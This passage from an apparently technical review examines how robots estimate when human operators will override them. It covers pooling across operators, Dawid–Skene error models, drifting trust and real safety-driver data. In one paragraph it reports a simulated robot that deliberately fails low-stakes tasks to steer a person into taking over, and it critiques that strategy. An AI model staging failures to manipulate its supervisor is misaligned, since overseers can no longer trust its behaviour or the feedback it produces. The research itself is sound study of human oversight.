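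Repetition doesn't reveal systematic mistakes. If the operator always misjudges one light door, the robot may find that a feature such as the door's colour predicts the answer there perfectly. Adding this feature will improve the robot's predictions, but it may then also hand over at other doors of the same colour.

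## Operators who disagree with one another

Basich and colleagues' simulations paired each robot with one operator at a time, but a robot that works all day will usually have several. Suppose two people supervise the campus robot on alternate shifts. The lenient operator overrides 5 percent of its attempts at green doors, and the strict operator overrides 95 percent. If the robot keeps a single record for both, its estimate of the override rate settles at 50 percent, which is wrong for each operator.

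With the costs from the driving simulation (1 for supervision, 10 for an override, 10 for handing over), the pooled estimate of the expected cost of supervision is 6, so the robot always chooses supervision. This is the right choice with the lenient operator, for whom the expected cost is 1.5, but with the strict operator it is 10.5, and handing over would be better.

The loss here is half a unit per attempt, but it can be larger. If the penalty for handing over were only 3 units, as in the earlier example of an operator standing at the door, the pooled robot would hand over to both people and lose 1.5 units on each attempt with the lenient one.

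Pooling the operators' overrides also distorts the decision about when the robot may work unsupervised. Suppose it may do so once its estimated override rate is below 0.15. If the two operators work equally many shifts, the pooled estimate stays far above that limit, so the lenient operator has to keep watching a robot they hardly ever interrupt. If the rota changes so that the lenient operator works nine shifts out of ten, the pooled rate falls to 0.14, and the robot may work unsupervised even on the strict operator's shifts, although neither the robot nor the operators have changed.

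Two consistent operators with opposite habits also look like one person who responds at random. A CAS would then search for a missing feature. If each operator always worked a particular shift, it might choose the time of day, which would predict their responses well until they swapped shifts.

### Separate profiles and partial pooling

The simplest remedy is a separate feedback profile for each operator, but this needs much more data. At the 185 attempts per estimate given by Hoeffding's bound, eight operators and 100 situations would take 148,000 attempts. A new operator also starts with no profile, even if the other seven agree about almost everything.

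A tutorial from Stan, a statistical software project, describes a middle course for repeated yes/no trials. Complete pooling assumes that everyone is the same, and no pooling assumes that people are unrelated. Partial pooling estimates from the data how similar they are. For override rates, it works like this:

1. Assume that each operator's true rate comes from one Beta distribution that describes the whole team.
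2. Estimate the team's average rate μ and the variance v of the true rates between operators.
3. Convert these into imaginary attempts, using α + β = μ(1 − μ)/v − 1 and α = μ(α + β).
4. Use α and β as the prior in each operator's Bayesian estimate.

The team's record gets more weight when the operators differ less. The table shows the estimates for a new operator who joins a team with an average override rate of 0.2.

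| Standard deviation between operators | Imaginary attempts | Estimate after 3 overrides in 3 attempts | Estimate after 15 overrides in 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 63 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| 0.10 | 15 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.73 |

When an operator overrides the robot three times early on, this is probably bad luck if the team nearly always agrees, but it probably reflects the operator's own habits if habits vary widely across the team.

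If half of a team's operators were lenient and half were strict, the prior would carry only about as much weight as a quarter of an attempt. A single override by a new operator would raise the estimate from 0.5 to 0.905 and the cost of supervision to 10.05 units. The robot would then give up on supervision after one unlucky attempt, as it can with simple counting, so it should try more than once in such a team.

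The second step is the hard one because chance makes observed rates differ more than true rates do. If every operator had a true rate of 0.2 and the robot had made ten attempts with each, the observed rates would still have a standard deviation of about 0.13. Having only two or three operators also gives very little evidence about how much people vary. A fully Bayesian version also puts a prior on α and β and averages over their plausible values.

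Another version models the log odds of an override as the team's value for the situation plus an adjustment for the operator. Suppose the team overrides 5 percent of attempts at light doors and 50 percent at heavy ones. An operator with an adjustment of 1.5 would override 19 percent at light doors and 82 percent at heavy ones. The robot can therefore learn from light doors that this operator is nervous, and expect more overrides at heavy doors before trying any. This assumes that each operator's adjustment is the same in every situation. Someone who objected only to heavy doors would need a separate adjustment for them.

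The evidence for partial pooling comes from studies of people who label data. *Bayesian modeling of multi-species labeling errors in ecological studies* (2024), which estimates how well people identify species, found that partially pooled models estimated each person's ability much better than separate models when labels were scarce. They also depended less on the choice of prior. The advantage shrank as labels accumulated. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of disagreement among people who label text, likewise finds that the most successful models use partial pooling. Robot operators, like these labellers, probably give few responses each, but they have to respond in real time, and their responses change what the robot does next.

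### The operator as an input

A classifier can take the operator's identity as a feature. In a simple logistic regression, this raises or lowers every prediction for that operator, as the adjustment above does. A random forest can also learn that one operator dislikes heavy doors and another dislikes crosswalks, if it has enough data on each operator.

Features that describe an operator's circumstances, such as months of experience, the number of robots they are watching or the quality of their connection, can help the robot with someone new, when the operator's identity doesn't. If operators with poor connections miss more problems, the robot can apply that to a new operator whose connection is poor.

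Either kind of feature can mislead the robot if the rota is too regular. If the strict operator works only nights, for example, the records can't show whether the overrides are due to the operator or the darkness, so the robot can't predict what the lenient operator would do at night. A few swapped shifts would separate the two causes, which more data from the regular rota can't do.

### Estimating errors without an answer key

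The remedies so far predict who will override but don't estimate who is right. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, addressed this problem for patient records, where several observers might disagree and nobody knew the true answer. Their method estimates each observer's error rates and the true answers together.

Suppose several operators review the same recordings of the robot. Each operator has their own error rates, m for missed problems and a for needless objections. The method has four steps:

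1. Guess which attempts were unacceptable, for example by majority vote.
2. Treat those guesses as true and calculate every operator's m and a.
3. Use these error rates to recalculate the probability that each attempt was unacceptable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the third step, a careful operator can outweigh two careless ones. Suppose 30 percent of attempts are unacceptable. One operator, with m = 0.05 and a = 0.02, objects to a recording. Two others, each with m = 0.5 and a = 0.1, don't. The two explanations have these weights:

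unacceptable: 0.3 × 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.071

acceptable: 0.7 × 0.02 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.011

The probability that the attempt was unacceptable is 0.071 / (0.071 + 0.011), or about 0.86, even though the operators voted two to one that it was acceptable.

Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the operators' mistakes are independent given the truth, which *Crowdsourcing via Annotator Co-occurrence Imputation and Provable Symmetric Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021) identifies as a key assumption. Their mistakes are not independent when they share a false belief or when fog hides the same robot error from all of them.

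An extension called GLAD deals with the fog by giving each recording a level of difficulty. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ability × ease))

An operator with an ability of 2 would be right 95 percent of the time about a clear recording (ease 1.5) and 62 percent of the time about a foggy one (ease 0.25). However, the 2021 crowdsourcing paper warns that it's unclear whether data can determine the parameters of models that include both ability and difficulty.

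### Dawid–Skene and blind spots

Ramakrishnan and colleagues used Dawid–Skene in their work on blind spots, but their only supervisor was a program. The labels conflicted because the learner was missing features and the demonstrations were ambiguous, not because people disagreed.

In one of their two test games, the learner moved a paddle to catch falling fruit. It had trained only with good fruit, but in the new version some fruit on the right side of the screen was bad, and the learner couldn't tell the difference. Each situation it could distinguish therefore had a list of labels, some "acceptable" and some "unacceptable". The researchers treated the situation as the item to classify and estimated one set of error rates for all the labels. When the supervisor judged the learner's actions directly, the researchers fixed the false-alarm rate at zero to match their program.

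Dawid–Skene did much better than majority voting when the researchers picked states at random and compared the learner's action with the supervisor's. Majority voting labeled most states safe because "acceptable" labels were far more common. With full demonstrations by a lenient supervisor, Dawid–Skene only matched majority voting. Many safe states had received "unacceptable" labels just because the supervisor took a different action from the learner, and Dawid–Skene couldn't distinguish these states from unsafe ones.

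The results depended heavily on the source of the labels. For states that the learner had labels for, Dawid–Skene had an F1 score of 0.84 with random states and a lenient supervisor, but 0.21 with that supervisor's demonstrations. F1, which has a maximum of 1, combines the share of predicted blind spots that are real with the share of real blind spots that the method finds. A skilled player stays away from bad fruit, so the demonstrations contained little information about the dangerous states near it.

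In these experiments, the strict supervisor accepted only the best action, while the lenient one in the fruit game objected only to roughly the worst 5 percent of possible mistakes. The same learner therefore had more blind spots under one supervisor than under the other. The researchers tested the two supervisors separately, so the learner never had to reconcile their labels. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) extended the work to supervisors whose demonstrations weren't optimal, again with one set of error rates. *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, also by Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, acknowledges in its abstract that the people who guide a robot have blind spots too.

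### One operator per event

Dawid–Skene suits robot logs poorly because usually only one operator sees each event. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) points out that the standard method then estimates that everyone is perfect. With one answer per event, the majority vote is that answer, so every operator agrees with the estimated truth and repeating the steps changes nothing. For the lenient and strict operators, the method would estimate that 5 percent of the robot's attempts were unacceptable on one shift and 95 percent on the other.

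Khetan and colleagues train a classifier on all the labels and use its predictions as a provisional truth. If the classifier is right on 90 percent of attempts, an operator who always answers correctly will agree with it 90 percent of the time, and one who answers at random will agree 50 percent of the time, so the two are easy to tell apart after enough attempts. The method then gives the better operator's labels more influence, retrains the classifier and compares again. In tests on image labels from simulated and real workers, they found that labeling as many images as possible once each was the best use of a fixed budget, provided the workers were good enough.

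*CROWDLAB* (2022) describes a related approach that adds the classifier's prediction to the Dawid–Skene calculation as if it came from another person. Each event in a robot log would then have two labels, one from the operator and one from the classifier. But the classifier learned from the operators' labels, so its predictions aren't independent of them and can repeat the operators' mistakes.

Both approaches also depend on the classifier having the right features. If one operator notices black ice that the robot can't detect, their overrides will look random given the classifier's features, and the method may rate the best operator on the team as unreliable. With only two operators, whose override rates are 5 and 95 percent at doors that look alike, the classifier provides no basis for trusting one over the other.

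A designer could instead create some overlap by asking three people to review a small sample of recordings. The designer could also follow the blind-spot study and treat each door as the item, so that different operators' visits to it count as several opinions. This works if the door is equally acceptable on every visit. If people sometimes stand behind it, a justified override will look like an operator's mistake.

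### A competence model that includes the operator

Mahmud and colleagues' contextual competence-aware system (CoCAS) adds a description of each operator, such as whether they are busy or tired, to the planning state, along with shared conditions such as the weather. The feedback profile and the cost of help depend on this description. The model also predicts how the description will change, so the robot can plan to reach a difficult place when the right person is available.

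In their example, a robot can cross icy ground to a destination worth 100 points or take a normal route to one worth 10. Experts can steer it across the ice, but apprentices would probably let it slide into water, which the rules forbid. Experts and apprentices are equally likely to be on duty. The original CAS can't tell them apart, so it estimates that its operator succeeds on ice about half the time and always goes to the 10-point destination. A CoCAS goes to the 100-point destination whenever an expert is on duty, and asks for help only where it needs it.

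In this example, the operators differ in their skill at the controls. Pooling can therefore mislead a robot even if every operator would approve and override exactly the same things.

The larger model needs more experience. Five operators with three possible states each produce 243 combinations, and the convergence proof requires the robot to keep visiting its situations in all of them. Tracking only the person on duty would reduce the number of combinations to 15.

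In the first of two simulations used to test the model, a drone had to take good photographs at four places and get an operator to verify them. The operator could be available, partly available or busy with other drones. The CoCAS reached 100 percent level-optimality, while the older model reached 78 percent because it averaged over the operator's states. This is evidence for including an operator's availability in the model, but the simulation didn't involve people who disagree about what the drone should do.

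In the second simulation, a delivery vehicle had two remote operators. The local one had a stable connection but could be busy. The global one was always available but had a consistency of 0.8 on a good connection and 0.7 on a bad one. When the time of day and the weather stayed fixed, both the CoCAS and the older model reached 100 percent level-optimality over the actions they took, though the older model took much longer. When those conditions changed between episodes, the CoCAS still reached 100 percent, but the older model fluctuated and fell as low as 70 percent. In both settings, the older model asked for help about twice as often as the CoCAS. The operators differed in availability and reliability, but the paper doesn't describe any difference in what they considered acceptable.

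Percentages like these can make the practical difference look larger than it is. In the example with the lenient and strict operators, suppose the robot can only choose between supervision and handing over. The pooled robot picks the right level on half of its attempts, but its average cost is 6 units, compared with 5.75 for a robot that knows which operator is on shift.

In the paper's drone simulation, the CoCAS scored 188 and the older model 116. The CoCAS earned less from the task (213 against 260), but it used far less of the operator's time, with a human cost of 24 against 144. In the delivery simulation, its average cost was lower on all eight routes, by between 1 and 19 percent. The drone figures come from planners that were given their true competence, so they compare plans and don't measure learning. The paper doesn't say whether this was also the case in the delivery simulation.

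In both simulations, the CoCAS received the operator's state at every step. A dispatcher's system could plausibly report who is on duty, whether they are busy and how good their connection is, but the robot would usually have to infer fatigue or distrust. The operators were programs, so the results don't show how much real operators differ.

### Error or a difference in standards

Suppose five operators review the same 100 recordings. In 20 of them, the robot opens a door safely but keeps people waiting. Two operators object to all 20, the other three object to none, and nobody objects to the remaining 80.

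If Dawid–Skene starts from a majority vote, it labels every recording acceptable and gives the two objectors a false-alarm rate of 20 percent. If it starts from the share of operators who object, which is 0.4 for each of the 20 recordings, it labels all 20 unacceptable and gives the other three operators a miss rate of 100 percent. The second result fits the data better because a single cause explains why the same two people always object together. But the method has to treat some operators as mistaken, and these five people may simply disagree about whether keeping others waiting matters.

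When operators disagree about a factual question, such as whether a push will break a hinge, the robot can treat the disagreement as error and average their judgments, since several judgments together are usually more reliable than one. But if it follows a single standard on every shift, the strict operator will still take over at a door that everyone else accepts. A robot that expected the team's usual override rate of 5 percent would keep choosing supervision on that person's shifts and keep being overridden.

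The opposite view, which *Beyond Consensus* calls perspectivist, treats disagreement between operators as a real difference that the model should keep. The robot would then hand over control on the strict operator's shifts and work under supervision on the lenient operator's. This fits the definition of competence in a CAS. However, the people around the robot don't choose who is on shift, and a pedestrian could find it less cautious one day than the day before. An operator who spends the shift reading messages will also look lenient, and the robot would treat that inattention as the operator's standard.

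A robot can use both the profile of the person on shift and the judgments of the whole team, for the same reason it needs both corrected and uncorrected estimates of the override rate. The profile predicts how much work a plan will give that person, while the team's judgments help the robot decide whether it is safe to work with nobody watching.

Asking operators for their reasons would help to separate disagreements about what will happen from disagreements about what is acceptable. An operator who overrides the robot because they expect the hinges to break might change their mind after seeing it open a hundred doors safely. An operator who objects because people have to wait would have no reason to change their mind after seeing the same thing.

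### Whose permission counts

Mahmud and colleagues made the feedback profile depend on the operator, and they mention doing the same for the autonomy profile as a possible next step. Without that change, if the lenient operator lets the robot open heavy doors unsupervised, that permission still applies when the strict operator comes on shift. Nobody has to watch the robot at that level, so the strict operator might not find out. Level-safety then holds only for the lenient operator, even though the strict one is now responsible for the robot.

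Having more operators also makes it more likely that someone will approve a level by mistake. If each of five people would wrongly approve a level 10 percent of the time, independently of the others, and one approval is enough, the robot has a 41 percent chance of getting it. Requiring all five to approve would reduce that to 0.001 percent. But if each person would approve a suitable level 90 percent of the time, all five would do so only 59 percent of the time, and one unusually strict operator could keep the robot at a lower level on everyone's shifts.

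Keeping a separate autonomy profile for each operator avoids that veto, but the robot then has to ask each of them separately. This seems reasonable when a bad decision would only annoy the person on shift, but the case for requiring everyone's agreement is stronger when a bad decision could injure someone else.

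## Operators who change over time

One operator's responses can differ between March and June as much as two colleagues' responses differ on the same day. The override rate can shift for at least four reasons:

- The operator learns what the robot can do. A new operator may take over at every heavy door and stop once they have seen the robot open a few.
- The operator's trust rises or falls with the robot's record. One broken hinge may bring a week of overrides at doors the robot opens well.
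- The operator is tired, busy or distracted. This can pass within minutes or hours.
- The standard changes. A building manager may decide that the robot must stay out of corridors during lectures.

Learning and trust often change together, but learning brings the operator's expectations closer to the robot's real success rate, while trust can move away from it after a lucky streak. The four changes also affect old records differently. A new standard makes them permanently wrong, but if the operator is tired one evening, the earlier records are accurate again the next morning.

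### How the robot's choices change the operator

The level of autonomy a robot chooses determines what the operator sees, which affects how they respond later. In Korkmaz and Bıyık's model, an operator who expected taking over at the glass jar to improve the outcome by 3 units did so with probability 0.84. Suppose the robot has since learned to avoid the jar, but the operator doesn't know this, and each safe pass they watch to the end cuts the improvement they expect by 20 percent. After five safe passes, the probability that they take over would be about 0.15.

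However, an override ends the attempt, so the operator sees a safe pass only when they hold back. At first this happens on about one attempt in six, and the operator would need an average of 14 supervised attempts to see five safe passes. If the robot handed over every time, the operator would never see one and the chance of an override would stay at 0.84, so the robot's prediction would be correct only because it kept handing over.

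A planner that treats the feedback profile as fixed can't account for changes in the operator. The contextual model of Mahmud and colleagues could, because it lets the robot's action and level of autonomy change the operator's state. In their example, a system may alert an operator when a vehicle enters a hazardous area, making the operator more attentive. A designer could represent trust in the same way if the robot could estimate it.

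### Forgetting old responses

The simplest way to follow a changing operator is to give old responses less weight. Suppose an operator overrides half of the robot's first 100 attempts at a door, and one in ten after that. If all responses count equally, the estimated override rate ten attempts after the change is (50 + 1)/110 on average, or 0.46. The average would take 700 attempts after the change to fall to 0.15, the limit for unsupervised driving in one of the 2022 simulations.

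An exponential average keeps a fraction w of the old estimate at each attempt:

new estimate = w × old estimate + (1 − w) × (1 for an override, 0 for silence)

If w is 0.9, the average estimate ten attempts after the change is 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.9¹⁰, or 0.24. After 20 attempts it is just below 0.15. But this estimate keeps fluctuating however long the robot works with the operator. For a true override rate p, its standard deviation settles at

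√(p(1 − p) × (1 − w)/(1 + w))

which is about 0.07 when p is 0.1. A single override raises the estimate from 0.10 to 0.19.

These fluctuations are risky if permissions are permanent, as they are under the gated exploration rule. Suppose the true override rate is 0.2, which is too high for unsupervised operation. There is a 51 percent chance that the next three attempts will all be silent, which would lower an estimate of 0.2 to 0.146. The robot would soon qualify by luck and keep the permission.

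Unlike an exponential average, a sliding window drops old responses completely and counts only the last N. It has the same trade-off, since a short window reacts quickly while a long one gives steadier estimates.

Discounted Dirichlet counts combine forgetting with a prior. The robot multiplies its counts by a factor such as 0.9 before adding each response. With that factor, the data never count for more than ten attempts, so an undiscounted prior keeps affecting the estimate. With a uniform prior and a true override rate of 0.1, the estimate settles around (1 + 1)/(2 + 10), or 0.17, which is above the limit.

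| Method | Average estimate ten attempts after the change | Standard deviation once settled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain count | 0.46 | Shrinks towards 0 |
| Exponential average, w = 0.99 | 0.46 | 0.02 |
| Exponential average, w = 0.9 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| Window of 50 | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| Window of 20 | 0.30 | 0.07 |
| Discounted counts, factor 0.9, fixed uniform prior | 0.28 | 0.06 |

Discounting by the day instead of by the attempt makes the robot less certain about places it hasn't visited recently. In the earlier example, 2 overrides in 40 attempts gave an estimate of 0.071 for building B. If the counts lost 10 percent of their weight each day, 20 days without a visit would raise the estimate to 0.18.

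Change-point detection keeps all the records until evidence of a change appears, then starts again. For example, the robot could discard its old records after eight silent attempts in a row. With the operator above, it would detect the change after an average of 13 attempts. If the override rate had stayed at 0.5, it would raise a false alarm about once every 510 attempts. Requiring 12 silent attempts would reduce false alarms to about one in 8,190 attempts, but the robot would then take 25 attempts to detect the real change. The new estimate should also leave out the silent attempts that triggered the alarm, since the robot selected them for being silent.

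Change-point detection suits sudden changes, such as a new standard, although it is easier to tell the robot when the standard takes effect. Exponential averages and discounted counts suit gradual learning. None of these methods suits fatigue very well, because fatigue recurs, and by the time the operator is tired again the robot may have lost what it learned the last time.

### An estimator for authority switching

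*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* proposes tracking a person's override probability with an exponential average within a single run, and with a plain count for each time step over many repetitions of the task. The printed formula for the average does not depend on who is in control. If the robot kept updating the estimate while the person was flying, and the weight w on the previous estimate was 0.9, 20 steps of manual control would reduce the estimate from 0.7 to 0.09, even though the person had nothing to override.

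The threshold for relying on an override depends on two costs. If h is the person's cost of taking over and a is the automatic controller's switching cost, the threshold is

h / (h + a)

The experiment simulated a small drone descending to a target height in 30 steps. With h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, the threshold was 0.6. The simulated person's override probability was 0.3 for the first 9 steps, 0.7 for the next 13 and 0.4 for the last 8.

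Over 1,000 runs, the switching policy had an average cost of 40.5, which was 6 percent lower than the 43.2 for a person who flew throughout and 11 percent lower than the 45.6 for the automatic controller alone. The paper's conclusion gives these reductions as 35 and 47 percent, which doesn't match its results table. A simpler rule, which gave the person control whenever the drone was too far from its target, had the highest average cost, at 55.3.

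The experiment doesn't test either estimator, because the policy was given the override probabilities. The researchers refer to a separate technical report for that evaluation. The exponential average might have performed poorly on this task. If w were 0.9 and the estimate started at 0.3, it would average only 0.598 by the end of the 13 attentive steps, just short of the threshold. With w = 0.7, the average would reach the threshold in four steps, but the estimate would have a standard deviation of about 0.19 once settled. Keeping a separate count for each time step would avoid the delay if the person's attention followed the same pattern on every flight.

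### Keeping a belief about the operator's state

An operator who alternates between alert and tired is easier to model as having two states than as having one changing override rate. Costen, Rigter and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Autonomy Systems with Stochastic Operator Models*, treat the operator's state as hidden. Their system keeps a probability for each state, updates these probabilities after every action, and uses them to decide who should take control next.

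In their main example, a drone has to take a good photograph at each of four places. An alert person succeeds 90 percent of the time, a tired person 30 percent, and the automatic controller 60 percent. Suppose the system thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the person is alert, and then the person takes a bad photograph. By Bayes' rule, the probability that they were alert becomes

(0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.36

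Even if they don't tire any further, their next photograph has only a 52 percent chance of being good, so the automatic controller is the better choice for it. A good photograph would instead have raised the probability to 92 percent.

In this example, the person can tire after each task and never recovers once tired. If the chance of being tired after n tasks is 50 percent, the chance of staying alert through one task is (1/2)^(1/n), or 0.91 for n = 7.

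Over 2,000 simulated flights, Costen and colleagues' system used less fuel than one that assumed people tire after a fixed number of tasks. The difference was much larger when both systems assumed n = 7 but the simulated person tired sooner. The fixed-schedule system kept giving control to a tired person, while theirs detected the bad photographs.

The researchers also used the computer game Angry Birds, with a strong and a weak program standing in for people of different skill. They recorded 150 games by each program to learn how it played. Tracking a belief about which program was playing helped when the system was unsure, and made little difference when the same program played nearly all the games. Neither experiment involved real people. In *Multi-Robot Allocation of Assistance from a Shared Uncertain Operator*, Costen, Gautier and colleagues consider several robots that share one operator,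 whose attention or skill may be hidden.

These systems learn about the operator from how well the operator performs when in control. A competence-aware system could apply the same idea to overrides, and it might then interpret attempts without an override very differently from an exponential average. Suppose an alert operator overrides 30 percent of attempts, a tired one overrides 5 percent, and there is an 80 percent chance that the operator is alert. After five attempts without an override, an exponential average with w = 0.9 would fall from the expected rate of 0.25 to 0.148, just low enough for unsupervised operation. A system that tracked the two states would instead lower the probability that the operator is alert to 46 percent.

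That conclusion depends on the robot's performance staying the same, since an improvement would also produce more silence. The system also needs records of how operators behave when alert and when tired, taken from periods when their state was known.

### Trust as a hidden state

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) presents a similar model in which the hidden state is trust, and tests it with people. A robot arm had to clear three plastic bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object themselves.

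The team earned 1 point if the robot moved a bottle, 2 for the can and 3 for the glass. If the robot failed, the team lost nothing for a bottle, 4 points for the can and 9 for the glass. An intervention scored 0. The researchers first collected usable data from 222 people online, who watched videos of the robot, chose whether to intervene, and rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each object.

The model has one part for how trust changes and another for how trust affects interventions. The next trust level is a linear function of the current one, plus noise, with a separate function for each type of outcome, such as a success with the can. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. After an intervention, trust stayed the same or fell slightly. This supports the earlier concern that a nervous operator who keeps taking over won't become less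 nervous.

Trust determines b, the person's estimate of the robot's chance of success. The probability that they let the robot continue is

S(b × points for success + (1 − b) × points for failure)

where S is the logistic function. If b falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the chance of an intervention rises from 14 to 65 percent for the glass, but only from 29 to 33 percent for a bottle. (It is fairly high for bottles even when b is 0.9 because the formula makes people's choices more random when little is at stake.)

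This model fitted the data slightly better than one without trust (log-likelihood −153.37 versus −156.40). But it has at least three more parameters, and a standard penalty for them would cancel most or all of the advantage.

The researchers then compared two robots, both of which always succeeded. The trust-aware robot moved the bottles first and the glass last. The other ignored changes in trust and started with the glass because it was worth the most.

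| Experiment | Participants | Interventions on the can, with the trust-aware robot | Interventions on the glass, with the trust-aware robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online videos | 201 | 54% lower | 31% lower |
| Real robot | 20 | 100% lower | 71% lower |

The trust-aware robot's teams also scored significantly more points in both experiments. This is good evidence that a robot's earlier actions change how people respond to later ones, but weaker evidence for the trust model itself, since a robot that always left the glass until last might have done as well without a trust model. Average trust over the whole task didn't differ significantly between the two groups.

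A competence-aware system that started with the glass would have recorded many overrides from people who had never seen it succeed. If it then stopped handling glasses, its estimate for operators in general would still be based on those overrides. Starting with low-risk objects would give it more representative data.

Chen and colleagues also simulated a robot that dropped the glass 90 percent of the time. If the simulated person seemed too trusting, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles so that the person would take over at the glass. This policy scored an average of −1.36 points, compared with −1.65 for one that maximised trust. The robot used this strategy partly because it had no way to speak. A competence-aware system could hand over control when it reached the glass. If it staged failures instead, the resulting overrides would be misleading evidence about how people respond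 to its normal work.

*Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) uses a similar model, in which trust depends on the type of incident, whether the person took over, and how the robot performed.

### Recent studies with participants

Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, tracked trust, perceived risk and mental workload in 16 people using a driving simulator. Each of these changes according to an equation such as

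next trust = a × current trust + b × road difficulty + c

where road difficulty is 1 in a construction zone and 0 elsewhere. The model predicts that drivers use the automation when their trust is high enough, their perceived risk is low enough or their workload is high enough. Each person has their own values for a, b, c and the three thresholds, and about eight minutes of driving can be enough to estimate them.

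The model fitted several participants well. Trust, perceived risk or both explained most participants' decisions. Workload mattered for only one, perhaps because drivers had nothing to do besides monitor the car. The researchers fitted and tested each person's model on the same drive, so the results don't show how well it would predict that person's decisions on the next drive.

A model like this conflicts with the competence-aware system's assumption that the operator's response depends only on the current situation and the previous level of autonomy. If trust recovers slowly after a construction zone, a driver may switch off the automation on an empty road just after the zone but leave it on ten minutes later. To predict this, the car would need a record of the construction zone.

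Williams, Chapman and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Modeling and Estimation in Human-Autonomy Interactions*, allowed trust to respond differently to good and bad performance, since some people lose trust quickly and regain it slowly. Their 51 participants supervised a simulated group of robots searching for survivors. They could intervene by changing how widely the robots spread out, which made the search faster but less reliable. The researchers fitted models to individuals, groups of similar people and everyone together, and suggest that the group models could help a system monitor trust without asking about it often. A robot could use such groups to predict how quickly a new operator's override rate would recover after a failure, though the interventions in this study were adjustments, not takeovers.

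In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)* (2026), 30 participants drove a simulated car alongside a robot car that was merging into traffic. The study compares three versions of the robot's controller by how much participants trusted them and how comfortable they felt. Participants controlled only their own car, so the study has no data on overrides.

### Whether operators settle

Basich and colleagues argue that operators' responses eventually settle, but this argument depends on the robot's abilities staying fixed. To help responses settle sooner, they suggest standard criteria for giving feedback and a training phase in which operators watch the robot work.

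A training phase would address the problem at the glass jar, where the operator took over so often that they rarely saw a safe pass. Standard criteria would help when people are unsure what counts as acceptable. The argument seems reasonable for an operator who is learning about an unchanging robot, but the evidence for it is limited. The simulated driver who became more consistent over four routes did so on a fixed schedule. Chen and colleagues' task had only five objects, and Jeevanandam and Jain left out the first part of each drive to reduce the effect of early changes in trust.

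An operator's fatigue and workload keep changing even if the robot never does. A plain count of approvals, overrides and interventions would mix the operator's tired and alert periods, much as a pooled record mixes two operators' decisions.

Software updates violate the assumption that abilities are fixed. Suppose there is an update every 200 attempts, and the operator overrides 50 percent of the first 50 attempts after each update and 10 percent of the rest. The override rate from a plain count would converge to 0.20 and stay above the 0.15 limit indefinitely, although the operator's settled rate is below it.

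The robot could store the software version with each response. After an update, it could treat the old estimate as a prior with the weight of perhaps ten attempts, so new responses would soon outweigh it. That weight should depend on the update, since a new door-opening program is little evidence of how the robot will handle crosswalks, and a corrected map may not change how it handles doors.

An update that makes the robot worse is more dangerous, because the operator may still trust it. Suppose that before the update, 5 percent of attempts were unacceptable, and the operator missed 10 percent of these and needlessly overrode 2 percent of the rest. The override rate was 6.4 percent. After the update, 20 percent of attempts are unacceptable, but the operator has stopped watching closely and misses 80 percent of them. If the operator still needlessly overrides 2 percent of the acceptable attempts,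 the override rate falls to 5.6 percent. Someone would have to review the attempts where the operator did not intervene to notice the problem, and the robot should return to supervised operation until that review is done.

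## Evidence from real operators

The simulated operators all followed rules that researchers had written. In 2022, Basich and colleagues also analysed overrides by two real people, the safety drivers of a prototype self-driving car. The car could drive under supervision or hand over completely, and a driver overrode it by braking or accelerating while it was in control.

### Two safety drivers

The researchers calculated how strongly eleven features of the situation correlated with three types of override. A correlation of 1 or −1 is a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means there is none. Their table identifies the features and override types only by number. These are some of the results:

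| Feature and override type | Driver 1 | Driver 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 4, type 1 | 0.375 | 0.384 |
| Feature 5, type 1 | −0.379 | −0.372 |
| Feature 1, type 2 | −0.146 | 0.255 |
| Feature 3, type 2 | 0.267 | −0.197 |
| Feature 11, type 3 | −0.168 | −0.549 |

Features 4 and 5 had almost the same relationship with type 1 overrides for both drivers. Features 1 and 3 had opposite relationships with type 2 overrides for the two drivers, so pooling their data would partly cancel out both patterns. The researchers concluded that no single feedback model fits everyone.

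They also say that no feature had a correlation stronger than ±0.4, which they take as a sign that even experts can't easily list every relevant feature in advance. But two of the 66 coefficients in their table are stronger, −0.410 and −0.549, both for driver 2. The slip makes little difference to their argument, because even a correlation of −0.549 accounts for only about 30 percent of the variation.

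A low correlation is weak evidence of a missing feature, though. Suppose a driver overrides the car every time it snows, it snows on 5 percent of attempts, and the driver overrides 30 percent of all attempts. The correlation between snow and overrides would be only 0.35.

The table may also exclude records in which the driver gave none of the three signals. For driver 1, adding the first column, 0.90 times the second and 0.72 times the third gives almost exactly zero for every feature, and driver 2's numbers fit a similar formula. This is most likely because every record contains exactly one of the three signals. If all three are types of override, as the table's caption indicates, the correlations show which kind of override a driver chose after deciding to intervene. A CAS must also learn what made the driver intervene.

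The table doesn't give the number of overrides, so the differences between the drivers could partly be due to chance. With 50 overrides per driver, the gap for feature 1 and type 2 would be about two standard errors, and chance alone would produce one or two gaps that large among 33 comparisons. With 500 per driver, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. The drivers may also have met different traffic or weather. This preliminary analysis shows that two people can differ, but it doesn't show how much people usually differ.

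### When people took over from a robot arm

Teegavarapu and colleagues collected more detailed data from eight people experienced in controlling robots remotely. Each supervised a simulated robot arm as it learned three tasks, watching from two camera angles and able to take over with a 3D mouse. The study produced 24 training runs and about 200,000 recorded steps.

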